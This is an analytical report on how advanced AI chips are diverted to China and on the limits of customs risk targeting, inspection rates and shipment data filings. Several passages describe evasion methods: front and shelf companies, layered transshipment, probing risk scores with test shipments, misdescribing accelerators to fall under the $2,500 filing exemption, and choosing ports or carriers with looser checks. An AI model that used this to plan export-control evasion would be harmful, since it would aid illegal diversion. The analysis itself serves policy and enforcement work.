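# Risk-based customs targeting and the diversion of AI chips

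## How controlled AI chips travel and which customs services see them

Customs services open very little of the cargo that crosses a border. Carriers and traders submit data about each shipment, a computer system scores the data for risk, and officers examine the highest-risk shipments. Governments built this method, known as risk-based targeting, to find drugs, weapons, counterfeits and unpaid duty. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Buyers there have turned to middlemen in third countries, so customs officers in those countries now have to look for AI chips too.

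An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training or running AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips at issue, and factories in Taiwan make them. The chips fall under export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods to certain destinations or users, or for certain uses. Whether customs can catch diverted chips depends on the scoring systems, how the chips travel, which borders they cross and whose law the officers there apply.

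### The chip as cargo

AI chips are rarely shipped bare. The smallest usual unit is a card, a circuit board with one accelerator and its memory, which weighs a little over a kilogram. A server holds eight accelerators on a shared board, in a steel case with ordinary processors, fans and power supplies. Nvidia lists its own eight-chip H100 server at about 130 kg. The largest unit is the rack, a cabinet of servers wired to work as one machine. Nvidia's 72-chip racks weigh around 1.4 tonnes.

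Prices in China give an idea of what a diverter could earn. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university's purchase in October 2026 of two cards with the H200, a chip one step up from the H100, for 437,350 yuan each (something over $60,000). A Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), puts the asking price of an eight-card H200 server at more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Sellers wanted more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Both server figures are asking prices from one unnamed person, so actual sales may have closed lower. At that asking price, an H200 server is worth well over $6,000 a kilogram, so air freight at a few dollars a kilogram is a negligible expense.

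AI chips mostly travel by air. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that more than two thirds of AI-related trade by value went by air in 2025. These goods made up 53.5% of the value of all air cargo and 7% of its volume. The category includes memory chips and storage units as well as servers, and the share of accelerators sent by air is probably higher. Whole racks also go by air. In July 2026 The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that AI-related shipments brought in up to half of the cargo revenue of EVA Airways, a Taiwanese carrier. Air transport leaves customs little time before the goods arrive. A container ship is at sea for days or weeks after the carrier has filed its manifest (the list of cargo aboard), while a freighter from Taipei lands in Kuala Lumpur in about five hours.

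Small size also makes chips easier to hide than other controlled technology. *From Reaction to Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares them with the most advanced chipmaking machines. One such machine costs $350 million and fills 13 truck-sized containers, and the manufacturer sold 53 of them in 2023. Nvidia shipped over a million leading-edge chips that year, at about $40,000 each, and 609 of them fit into a single freight box. That last figure is based on volume alone and somewhat overstates what a smuggler could move in one box, because 609 finished cards would weigh about 700 kg. But even a tenth of that load would be worth more than $2 million.

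### Diversion, smuggling and misdeclaration

News reports tend to call every illicit chip shipment smuggling. For judging what customs can do, it helps to keep three words apart.

Smuggling in the narrow sense means getting goods past customs hidden or undeclared. In March 2023, officers at Gongbei, the crossing from Macau into mainland China, noticed a man with ill-fitting clothes and a strange gait. He had 239 computer processors (ordinary ones, not accelerators) wrapped around his abdomen and legs. Harithas (2024) describes the case in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a CSIS study of how chips might evade controls.

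Misdeclaration is a false statement to customs about what the goods are, what they are worth or where they are going. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes AI servers that travelled openly as freight, with papers that listed them as electric components.

Diversion means sending goods to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed, whether or not anyone lies to customs. According to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) and customs department are looking into whether chips imported by the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliate later left the country. The US government has since blacklisted Megaspeed on suspicion of diverting Nvidia hardware to China. The suspicion remains unproven, and Malaysia's prime minister said in mid-November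 that there was no indication of diversion.

Diversion is hard for customs to detect when the declaration is accurate. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur orders forty servers. The invoice, weight, tariff code, consignee and address are all correct, and the company exists and will take delivery, but it lied to the seller about who would use the machines. An officer who inspects or X-rays the crate will find that it matches the declaration. To suspect anything, the officer would need facts from other sources, such as who owns the company, how old it is, who paid, and whether it has a building with enough power to run forty servers.

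Harithas distinguishes several kinds of company that serve this purpose. A front company does some real business, a shell company exists only on paper, and a shelf company is an old, dormant registration that someone revives to make the buyer seem established. In one case from the study, a Cyprus company bought American microelectronics and told suppliers that the parts were for fire safety systems and would stay in Cyprus or other third countries. The intended customer was a Russian firm that equips military manufacturers.

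Harithas's account of chip smuggling begins with procurement through such companies. It describes eleven tactics across four stages: initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, port exit, and transshipment, which is the movement of cargo through third countries on the way to its destination. Buyers can use front companies or get surplus stock from small resellers with lax checks. To get past customs, smugglers can use bribery or human carriers, take the chips apart, or hide them among ordinary goods or inside other electronics. To get cargo out of the port, they can hire a small private courier, put the goods in somebody else's container or, less plausibly, use a submersible.

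Harithas rates each tactic by its chance of evading detection, with human carriers rated low and transshipment high. The ratings are informed guesses based on a few cases and some invented scenarios, not on seizure statistics. They are still useful as a guide to the tactics, because customs officers directly see only some of the eleven.

Harithas argues that the odds of evasion rise steeply as smugglers add transit countries and layer their tactics. But every further border is another chance of being caught, so the claim can hold only if the smuggler picks borders where that chance is close to nil, or if each leg makes the cargo look more ordinary to the next officer. Both are plausible. For example, a server that enters a country as a server and leaves as "computer parts" from a local trading firm has lost most of the details that would have drawn attention.

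### One server, four customs services

American export law applies to the chips and to the people who handle them, even outside the United States. It does so mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which subjects items made abroad with American technology to US export regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that this rule still covers advanced computing chips bound for any destination. A reseller in Malaysia who sends a controlled server to China without a US licence therefore breaks US law and risks prosecution or blacklisting, but the Malaysian customs officer who clears the shipment breaks no law unless Malaysian law forbids it.

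Contract manufacturers assemble some AI servers in Taiwan, where the chips are fabricated, and others in Mexico, the United States and Southeast Asia. When a server leaves Taiwan, Taiwan's Customs Administration receives the export declaration. Its officers enforce Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, which requires permits for strategic high-tech goods. The exporter must also obey US rules, but there is no US export declaration because the server isn't shipped from the United States.

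The buyer is in Malaysia. The Royal Malaysian Customs Department handles the arrival, collects any duties and taxes owed, and enforces Malaysian import law. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that this law does not require a licence to import AI chips. One result was evident in parliament on 1 December 2026, when Malaysia's trade minister asked how Washington expected his country to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" and requested a list of Nvidia's customers, according to *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026). Every import declaration names a consignee, but tariff codes are probably part of the reason the importers are hard to identify. International codes put AI servers under the same heading as other computers, so a search of customs records for importers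 of "computers" returns many firms that have nothing to do with AI.

Malaysia does have a rule for cases where the buyer is a front and the server moves on, perhaps through a free trade zone, where goods can be stored and reloaded without paying import duty. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) required a strategic trade permit from 14 July 2025 for anyone who exports such chips or moves them through the country. The ministry relied on the catch-all clause of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, under which a trader who knows or has reason to suspect that an unlisted item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it. AI chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic items at the time, and the ministry presented the measure as a way to close the gap while it considered listing them.

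The permit requirement gives Malaysian officers clear grounds to stop a server from leaving the country. But it helps them only if they know that a crate contains a server, and a diverter is very unlikely to file an honest application. MITI's announcement also didn't define "US origin", and a chip designed in California and made in Taiwan could well count as Taiwanese under ordinary customs rules of origin.

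The next stop is Hong Kong, a separate customs territory with its own Customs and Excise Department. Its officers enforce Hong Kong's import and export declarations and its own licensing of strategic goods. The Hong Kong government's stated policy is to apply United Nations sanctions and disregard those that individual countries impose. Morrison Foerster points out that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a controlled server needs the same American licence for Hong Kong as for Shanghai, but the officers at Hong Kong's airport have no duty to ask for it.

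The server finally crosses into mainland China, where the General Administration of Customs enforces Chinese tariffs, taxes and import permissions. It has now passed four customs services. US Customs and Border Protection was not one of them, because it examines goods that enter or leave the United States, and nothing on this route did. The servers that Malaysia intercepted in October 2026 were also travelling from one Asian country to another.

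The other US instrument is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces the chip controls. It can investigate abroad but has few people to do so. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that the bureau's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew. CNAS estimated that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double the bureau's annual enforcement budget.

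Foreign customs services therefore do most of the checking. Harithas observes that they have historically concentrated on imports, which are subject to tariffs, and treated exports as harmless or welcome. Cross-border cooperation has also been patchy. According to Teoh, Singapore's authorities said in November 2026 that they had received limited help from their US counterparts in a 2025 probe into Megaspeed and other companies.

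### The American rules as of December 2026

The most recent change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies at once, while the public can still comment. Exporters now need a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries where the Commerce Department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The requirement also covers re-exports from third countries and transfers within each of the five. The sale from Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur in the example above used to need no US licence, but would now need one.

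Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting terms, so an American cloud company can keep equipping its data centre in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster also describe a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way, so some servers may still arrive under the old rules until about 19 December.

The rule also requires a licence for exports to anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Customs cannot help at all with this part of the rule, because a Chinese company that rents a server in Malaysia can use the chips without any cargo moving. Teoh cites industry sources who estimate that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese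 market. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers.

Washington has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing under US export controls. Malaysia has partly cooperated. The News International reports that it told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to deal with the seven blacklisted Megaspeed companies, but the prime minister refused any condition that would keep Chinese firms from investing in the country.

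Some advanced chips may go to China lawfully. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Blackwell data-centre chips such as the B200, with a processing performance of around 36,000, do not. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount sold for use in the United States, according to the text in the Federal Register, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Licensed chips therefore cross an American border, where officers get a good look at them, but those officers seldom see unlicensed chips.

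Weaker products need no such licence, and they ship in large numbers. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with US rules. A customs officer anywhere on the route who finds Nvidia cards bound for China therefore cannot conclude from that alone that the shipment is illegal.

### What Chinese customs looks for

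Chinese customs officers do inspect Nvidia chips, sometimes strictly. In the autumn of 2025 Beijing sent teams of them to major ports to check semiconductor shipments, according to a press report summarised in OODA Loop's *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. They started with two models that US rules allowed Nvidia to sell in China, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had weakened to meet those rules. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to stop ordering them and to rely less on American technology.

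The H200 ran into the same obstacle in 2026. The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms by May, but in July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). China let in the first deliveries in August under individual import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each buyer's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November. If they and Kessler are both right, nearly all of those chips arrived within four months.

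Even so, several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each with Beijing's consent, and AsiaOne's report also mentions small quantities that entered through intermediaries and indirect routes. A Chinese customs officer may well turn back an H200 even if the seller holds a valid American licence. The officer has no duty to Washington to stop a Blackwell server that arrives without a licence, and how the officer treats it depends on the tax due and on which chips Beijing currently wants its companies to buy.

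## Inspection rates: how much cargo is scanned or opened

Customs officers check cargo at three levels. Screening means checking the data about a shipment. Scanning means imaging the cargo from outside, usually with X-rays or gamma rays. Opening means unloading the container and looking at the goods. People use "inspection rate" for all three, so a customs service that screens all cargo but scans or opens only 2% could report a rate of either 100% or 2%.

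"Examination" is also ambiguous. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, uses it in *Supply Chain Security* (2012) to mean either a scan or a physical inspection. A port that "examined" 5% of its containers may therefore have opened very few of them.

GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) describes how US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) applies the three levels to sea containers bound for the United States. Carriers and importers send CBP their data at least 24 hours before loading at the foreign port. Software scores the data, and officers research the shipments that look risky. At 61 foreign ports, CBP staff can ask the host country's customs service to scan a suspicious container. If the image shows an anomaly, they ask the host to open the container, and if the host refuses, they can block the loading or mark the container for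 a check on arrival. At American ports, officers likewise start by scanning the containers that the targeting staff selected. If the image shows an anomaly, they move the container to an examination station for unloading; otherwise, they usually don't open it.

### Published rates

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, reports border statistics to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025) and *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), the testimony of a GAO director, give scanning rates for traffic entering the United States. For Malaysia, The Star's *Customs achieves 100% scanning of inbound containers at West Port last year* (2025) reports a customs department statement about a large container port near Kuala Lumpur. American fiscal years run from October to September.

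| Arriving traffic | Period | Level | Share checked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US imports by sea, land and air | Fiscal 2022 | Screening | All | Department of Homeland Security |
| US sea containers | Fiscal 2024 | Scanning | 2% | Congressional Research Service |
| US rail cars | Fiscal 2024 | Scanning | 98% | Congressional Research Service |
| US commercial trucks | Fiscal 2024 | Scanning | 15% | Congressional Research Service |
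| US commercial trucks | Fiscal 2024 | Scanning | 27% | Benedict |
| US passenger vehicles | Fiscal 2024 | Scanning | 1% | Congressional Research Service |
| US passenger vehicles | Fiscal 2024 | Scanning | 8% | Benedict |
| Import containers at West Port, Malaysia | 2024 | Scanning | All | The Star |

The two sets of figures for trucks and cars may disagree because one uses an older count or because they divide by different totals. Scanning rates vary widely by mode of transport. CBP scans nearly every rail car but only about one sea container in fifty. Officers probably open an even smaller share of sea containers, if they mostly open them after a suspicious scan.

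Raw counts can make scanning look more thorough than it is. In *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*, Sabatino (2026) told Congress on CBP's behalf that officers had scanned over 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal 2025. But Benedict's traffic figures imply that about 98 million passenger vehicles crossed the land borders the year before, not counting trucks, trains or ships.

Inspection rates also depend on whether shipments or containers are counted. In fiscal 2013, about 12 million shipments reached American seaports in 12.6 million containers, but a shipment can fill several containers or share one with other shipments. If officers scan a container holding thirty small consignments, they have scanned one container but thirty shipments.

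The larger problem for AI chips is that these scanning rates exclude air cargo, and most AI chips travel by air. The rates also cover only arriving goods. In Malaysia, for example, customs put about 1.42 million import containers through five scanning machines at West Port in 2024. According to the same statement, most containers at the port are transshipment cargo, and the department claimed full scanning only for imports. The 100% rate would not cover either leg for a server that enters Malaysia by air and leaves by sea.

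CBP scans some exports. HSToday's *CBP's Baltimore Field Office Recovered 307 Stolen Vehicles Being Exported Overseas* reports on a year's finds at seaports, where officers combine intelligence with images of export containers. The number of recovered cars doesn't reveal the export scanning rate, and cars are among the easiest things to recognise in an X-ray image of a container. The case does show that CBP can check outgoing cargo at American ports when it has a reason to. For servers on the Taiwan–Malaysia–Hong Kong route, however, only the rates at the Asian airports and seaports matter.

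### What happens to high-risk cargo

A low overall inspection rate would matter less if officers checked all the cargo that the software marks as high-risk. CBP policy requires officers to hold high-risk sea shipments and at least scan them, unless they can justify a waiver.

The most detailed public account of this process, GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2015), covers fiscal years 2009 to 2013, when an average of 11.6 million shipments a year arrived by sea. CBP's system rated less than 1% of them high risk, and officers examined the vast majority of those. For less than 10% of the high-risk shipments, an officer had waived the examination or there was no record of either an examination or a waiver. GAO left the exact numbers out of the public version because CBP considered them sensitive.

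Much of the last group came from bad records. GAO reviewed 40 such shipments from fiscal 2013 with CBP staff and found that only two had gone through with neither an examination nor a waiver. Officers had examined or waived 12 others, but the system did not show it. The remaining 26 were never high-risk arrivals, because the carrier had cancelled the shipment or the score was below the threshold when the cargo arrived. The sample was small and not random, so two in 40 is not a national estimate.

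CBP allowed waivers for certain standard categories of cargo but had never defined the categories. The four targeting units that GAO visited interpreted them differently, so a shipment that was waived at one port could be scanned at another.

Later figures are harder to interpret. In fiscal 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security, about 4,000 high-risk containers arrived at seaports, and officers "reviewed, assessed, or scanned" 2,000, which the department reports as 60%. The department divides one year's checks by the previous year's arrivals, so this figure doesn't mean that 40% went unchecked. CBP also deals with much of the risky cargo before it sails, and counted 87,000 high-risk bills of lading (the carrier's document for a shipment) as checked before arrival that year. But the records don't separate scans from reviews of paperwork, so they don't show how many of the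 2,000 containers, or of the shipments covered by the 87,000 bills, were scanned.

In 2015, CBP set a goal of inspecting 100% of high-risk trucks and containers. Benedict reports that CBP never clearly defined "high-risk" for this purpose, and that officials therefore have not reported any results. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) found a similar problem across the department, where 19 of the 40 border metrics it reported differed in scope or calculation from their legal definitions.

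Even a perfect inspection record would do little to stop the diversion of AI chips, because "high risk" in the GAO study and in the department's container statistics refers to national security criteria that CBP designed mainly to find terrorists' weapons. There is no reason for a crate of servers from a known freight company to score highly on them. For chips, the relevant figure would be the share of shipments flagged for possible diversion that a customs service then examined.

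### What limits the rate

GAO's recent work on scanning equipment covers land crossings, so the numbers do not apply to seaports or airports, but the obstacles are probably similar. Benedict reports that CBP's large scanners were available 90% of the time in fiscal 2024, against a target of 95%. Just over half of the machines met the target. Outages explain little of the low national scanning rates, though they annoy officers who depend on a particular machine. Raising availability from 90% to 95% would add less than 6% to capacity, which would lift a truck scanning rate of 27% to about 28.5%.

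Staffing is a tighter limit. Scanners used to be mostly in secondary inspection areas, where officers sent only the vehicles they already had doubts about. CBP has been moving them ahead of the inspection booths so that nearly every vehicle in the lane drives through, which produces far more images for staff to review. Officials at all four field offices using scanners placed this way told GAO that they did not always have enough staff to use them fully. CBP wants to send the images to regional centres and have software sort them, but the software was not yet in use as of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

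Problems with space and construction take longer to fix. CBP's plans left out nine crossings on the Mexican border that carry about 30% of all passenger vehicles entering by land. Three of the busiest, including San Ysidro near San Diego, had no room for scanners in front of the booths. Some machines also interfere with nearby radiation detectors. The estimated cost of installing a truck scanner rose from $1.3 million in 2020 to $4.1 million in 2023, and CBP later expected the remaining ones to cost up to $9.7 million each. By February 2025, 52 of 153 new systems were fully working. In December 2025, Sabatino said that CBP had 405 large scanners, old and new, and aimed to scan 70% of trucks and 40% of passenger vehicles at the Mexican border by the end of September 2026.

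Scanning is quick. Each of the five machines at West Port would have to scan a container about every two minutes, day and night, to reach 1.42 million in a year. Opening a container takes far more labour, because workers must unload it and officers must go through the contents. Malaysian customs opens containers when the image does not match the declared goods. It says importers pay the port operator 500 to 700 ringgit (roughly $110 to $160) for physical inspections of waste and scrap shipments. Such a fee is trivial for an AI server that sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Delay matters more, above all to lawful traders who pay for air freight to get goods quickly.

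A 2007 US law required foreign ports to scan every US-bound container with both imaging equipment and radiation detectors by July 2012. It allowed extensions where, for example, ports lacked suitable equipment or scanning would delay trade. The Secretary of Homeland Security postponed the deadline to 2014, and a successor postponed it again to 2016, judging full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive" and a poor use of public money even in the long term. In 2009 GAO asked CBP to study the requirement's feasibility, costs and benefits, but CBP had not done so by 2015.

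In 2024, 12 years after the original deadline, CBP's staff at the 61 foreign ports were still selecting high-risk containers to check. A 2021 law required only a plan for scanning all vehicles and freight trains at land crossings by 2027. CBP now expects to finish its planned installations in December 2029, and they don't cover the nine crossings.

### One illicit box at a port that opens 3%

Suppose a port receives 100,000 boxes and opens 3,000 of them. If officers picked boxes at random, a smuggler's box would have a 3% chance of being opened. The table uses invented numbers to show a more realistic pattern.

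| Type of box | Boxes | Opened | Chance for one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk score | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% |
| New trader or unusual goods | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Established trader, ordinary goods | 88,000 | 200 | 0.23% |
| All boxes | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% |

A box at this port has a 90% chance of being inspected if the customs service has a tip about the smuggler's company, and about a 1 in 440 chance if it looks like routine trade. Hardly any box has a chance near 3%.

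The average for illicit boxes depends on how they are spread over the three rows. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of illicit boxes in the first, second and third rows. The chance that officers open a randomly chosen illicit box is then

90% × *a* + 10% × *b* + 0.23% × *c*.

If illicit boxes were spread across the risk levels like all other boxes (2%, 10% and 88%), the port would inspect 3% of them. If half had high risk scores and half looked routine, it would inspect about 45%. If all of them looked routine, it would inspect 0.23%. The port's published inspection rate would be 3% in all three cases.

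This is why diverters put so much effort into front and shelf companies. They try to get a shipment into the bottom row by giving the buyer a plausible history and the goods a dull description. More inspections may not help. If the port doubled its rate to 6% and used all 3,000 extra openings on new traders and unusual goods, the chance of being opened would rise from 10% to 40% in the middle row, but would still be 1 in 440 for a server in the bottom row. Even if an officer opens the box, they still have to recognise the chips.

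Real ports also differ in which cargo they examine. HSToday describes a 2022 GAO review of sea cargo shipped outside containers, including goods in large wooden crates, which can hide contraband as well as containers can. Nine of the ports in the review handled crates. Five had extra procedures, such as examining every crated shipment, while the other four examined only crates flagged by CBP's system or staff. A shipper can choose the port, and could therefore avoid one that examines every crate by using one that examines only flagged crates.

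## Risk scores: how shipment data select cargo for examination

At the imaginary port above, officers knew which boxes had high risk scores before opening any. In the United States, such scores come from the Automated Targeting System, software that CBP introduced in 1999. It is probably the best-documented system of its kind, because GAO has audited it several times. Other customs services have their own rules, but it is common to score cargo by adding up warning signs in shipping data.

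### From data to examination

GAO's 2012 audit describes the process for sea cargo. The system combines data from the carrier and the importer into one record for each shipment, then runs the record through a set of rules. Each rule checks for one warning sign. Some rules compare the names of the companies involved with lists of known terrorists and records of earlier violations. Others check whether the data are complete, for example whether the importer's address is included.

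Every rule has a weight, which is a fixed number of points. If the warning sign is present, the system adds the weight to the shipment's score. With *n* rules,

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where *w* is a rule's weight and *x* is 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it isn't. Cut-off points then divide the scores into low, medium and high risk. The score can change while the ship is at sea, because carriers and importers amend their data.

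Officers must review the data for every medium-risk and high-risk shipment before they release or examine it. They may waive the examination of a high-risk shipment if further research removes the suspicion. They search the web for the company and its address, look up its directors and assets in a commercial database, and check visa records for the people involved. Sometimes they find that a clerical error caused a medium score, and they release the shipment. They can also pick out a low-risk shipment because it resembles a recent seizure.

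Officers at all six targeting units GAO visited said the score was only their starting point. Five of the units ran searches to make sure someone looked at the data for every shipment, whatever its score. Ports also examined some containers regardless of risk, for example by scanning every seventh one unloaded from a ship, so smugglers couldn't avoid these checks by making their paperwork look less suspicious.

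The cut-off for high risk depends on staffing as well as danger, since each high-risk shipment creates work for an officer. When CBP chose a new set of weights in 2011, it compared the options by how many shipments each would mark as high risk. It could not show GAO any evidence that the version it picked was better at finding threats.

The public knows the method and a few types of rule, but not the individual rules, their weights or the cut-offs. CBP also had GAO leave out examples of how officers use particular data and the dates when the criteria changed. This secrecy makes it harder for smugglers to design a shipment that scores low, but a patient smuggler can still send harmless test shipments and see which ones officers hold. The system has separate sets of rules for different threats, such as terrorism and drug trafficking. GAO's public audits don't mention a set for diverted chips.

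### What importers and carriers report

A score can only use data that someone has submitted. For sea cargo, GAO's 2017 review lists the importer security filing, a set of ten facts that importers must send besides the carrier's manifest. For air cargo, the rules are in CBP's *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025). The table shows what CBP receives for cargo bound for the United States, except the air screening fields it added in 2025.

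| Data | Main contents | Who supplies them | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea manifest | Shipper, consignee, description of the goods | Carrier | 24 hours before loading |
| Importer security filing | Seller, buyer, importer's number, consignee's number, manufacturer, delivery address, country of origin, tariff code, place of packing, firm that packed the container | Importer or its agent | 24 hours before loading |
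| Ship's stow plan | Position of each container on board | Carrier | 48 hours after leaving the last foreign port |
| Container status messages | Movements of each container, and whether it is full or empty | Carrier | 24 hours after the carrier records them |
| Air advance screening | Shipper, consignee, description, number of packages, weight, waybill number | Airline, freight forwarder, customs broker or express company | Before loading |
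| Air manifest | The same, plus flight, airports, arrival date and details of combined or split shipments | Airline or another approved filer | Four hours before arrival, or at departure from nearby airports |

The air data have no separate field for the value of the goods or their tariff code. The customs entry provides both, and the importer may file it up to 15 days after arrival.

Much of the shipment data is second-hand. Two of the three importers GAO interviewed said their biggest difficulty was depending on other companies for the facts. An air filer that cannot verify a detail is allowed to report what it reasonably believes to be true. An honest forwarder and airline can therefore pass on a shipper's false description without breaking the rules.

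In November 2025, CBP added fields that could help expose front companies. According to CBP's *Update Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025), filers must now give the consignee's phone number and email address and the place where the goods were packed or collected. Unless the shipper has been through an approved vetting scheme, filers must also report when the shipper opened its account with the forwarder or airline, how often it ships, and the IP address it used to create the account. With these details, CBP could notice, for example, a month-old account that suddenly sends half a tonne of electronics.

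CBP introduced the new fields to keep bombs off aircraft, after incendiary devices started fires at European cargo facilities in July 2024. It has since postponed their full enforcement from November 2026 to 1 May 2027. The fields apply only to flights into the United States, so they don't help officers in Kuala Lumpur or Hong Kong.

### What exporters report

Export data are more useful for catching diverted chips, because export controls apply to goods leaving the country. Some AI servers leave from American airports and seaports. For the main American record, the Electronic Export Information, the exporter or its agent submits a filing to the government's Automated Export System. BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities*, the text of the rules as of October 2025, lists the filing's contents: the parties' names and addresses, the tariff code, the description, quantity and value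 of the goods, and the licence or other legal basis for the export. Where required, the filing also includes the Export Control Classification Number, which shows the item's place on the US list of controlled goods.

An honest filing for an AI chip is easy to recognise. Advanced chips and the computers that contain them have their own control numbers, 3A090 and 4A090. Some products fall under other numbers but still meet the performance thresholds for AI chips, and exporters must begin the descriptions of these with the marker ".z". A computer can find such filings in seconds and check them against the licences that BIS has issued. But a smuggler will leave out the marker, state that no licence is required and describe the server as an ordinary computer, so the filing will be flagged only if something else about it looks suspicious.

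The Census Bureau's *Current FTR*, the US foreign trade regulations, requires exporters to file shipment data 24 hours before loading a ship but only two hours before an aircraft's scheduled departure. By the air deadline, a crate is probably at the airport and may already be strapped to a pallet with other cargo.

Exporters usually don't have to submit an export filing if the goods under one tariff code are worth $2,500 or less. The exemption excludes goods that need a licence and, for shipments to China, anything on the control list. It still covers uncontrolled goods, which American rules call EAR99, as the Census Bureau explained when the China rule took effect in 2020. A smuggler can therefore avoid the filing by falsely describing an accelerator card as an uncontrolled part worth $2,000.

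Some exporters may also file up to five days after the goods have left. This option was designed for exports such as farm goods, whose final quantity or buyer may be unknown at departure. The Census Bureau, CBP and BIS vet the companies that apply, and goods that need a BIS licence don't qualify. For chips this is probably a smaller gap than the value exemption, because a new front company would first have to pass the vetting.

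### Is an electronic export manifest mandatory?

The carrier's export manifest could help expose a false or missing export filing if CBP received it in time. As of December 2026, electronic export manifests appear to be compulsory only for trains. CBP's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection publishes Final Rule* (2026) announced that requirement for rail cargo to Canada and Mexico. The requirement took effect on 26 October 2026, but CBP will not enforce it until 26 October 2027.

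Ocean carriers still file export manifests mostly on paper. For most destinations, they can submit the complete manifest up to four business days after the ship leaves, and approved carriers that file through the Automated Export System have ten days. CBP's *Electronic Export Manifest for Vessel Cargo* (2026), a rule proposed in February, would require eight basic facts 24 hours before loading and the rest two hours before departure. CBP acknowledged in the proposal that late manifests and the $2,500 exemption allow many shipments to leave before it can review them.

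CBP had not finalized the proposed rule by May. That month it renewed the voluntary trial that the rule would replace, as its *Automated Commercial Environment (ACE) Export Manifest for Vessel Cargo Test* (2026) announced. An overview of CBP's plans by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *E-Bonds, De Minimis, Export Manifests Among Upcoming CBP Rules* (2026), lists the rail rule but no export manifest rule for ships or aircraft.

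Air cargo is furthest behind, although most AI chips travel by air. A Federal Register (2026) notice extended a voluntary trial for airlines and forwarders, which began in 2015, for two years from 6 May 2026. Participants send the shipper, consignee, description, weight and export filing number at least four hours before loading. Officers can then compare this information with the exporter's filing and ask why, for example, the airline and the exporter name different consignees. Because the trial is voluntary, a smuggler can avoid this check by using an airline and a forwarder that have not joined.

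### Cargo that only changes planes

When a crate only changes planes in Kuala Lumpur, no Malaysian importer buys it, pays duty on it or files an import declaration. Customs officers at a transit hub usually have little more than the carrier's manifest to work from.

For sea cargo that only passes through the United States, CBP requires five facts instead of ten: who booked the cargo space, the foreign port of unloading, the place of delivery, the party that will receive the goods, and the tariff code. It does not require the seller, the buyer, the manufacturer or the country of origin. GAO found that CBP received this shorter filing for only 68% of such shipments in 2012 and 80% in 2015, when the rate for the full filing was 99%. CBP had decided not to enforce the requirement because the rule sometimes made a company responsible for facts that it had no good way of knowing. Goods in transit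 also don't need an American export filing.

Air freight forwarders often combine several customers' goods into one consignment. The airline issues a master air waybill for the whole consignment, which lists the flight and route. Each customer's goods also have a separate house air waybill with the details of that shipment. An officer who receives only the master waybill may see one forwarder sending a "consolidation" to another. The officer needs both documents to notice that a new company is receiving goods by an odd route.

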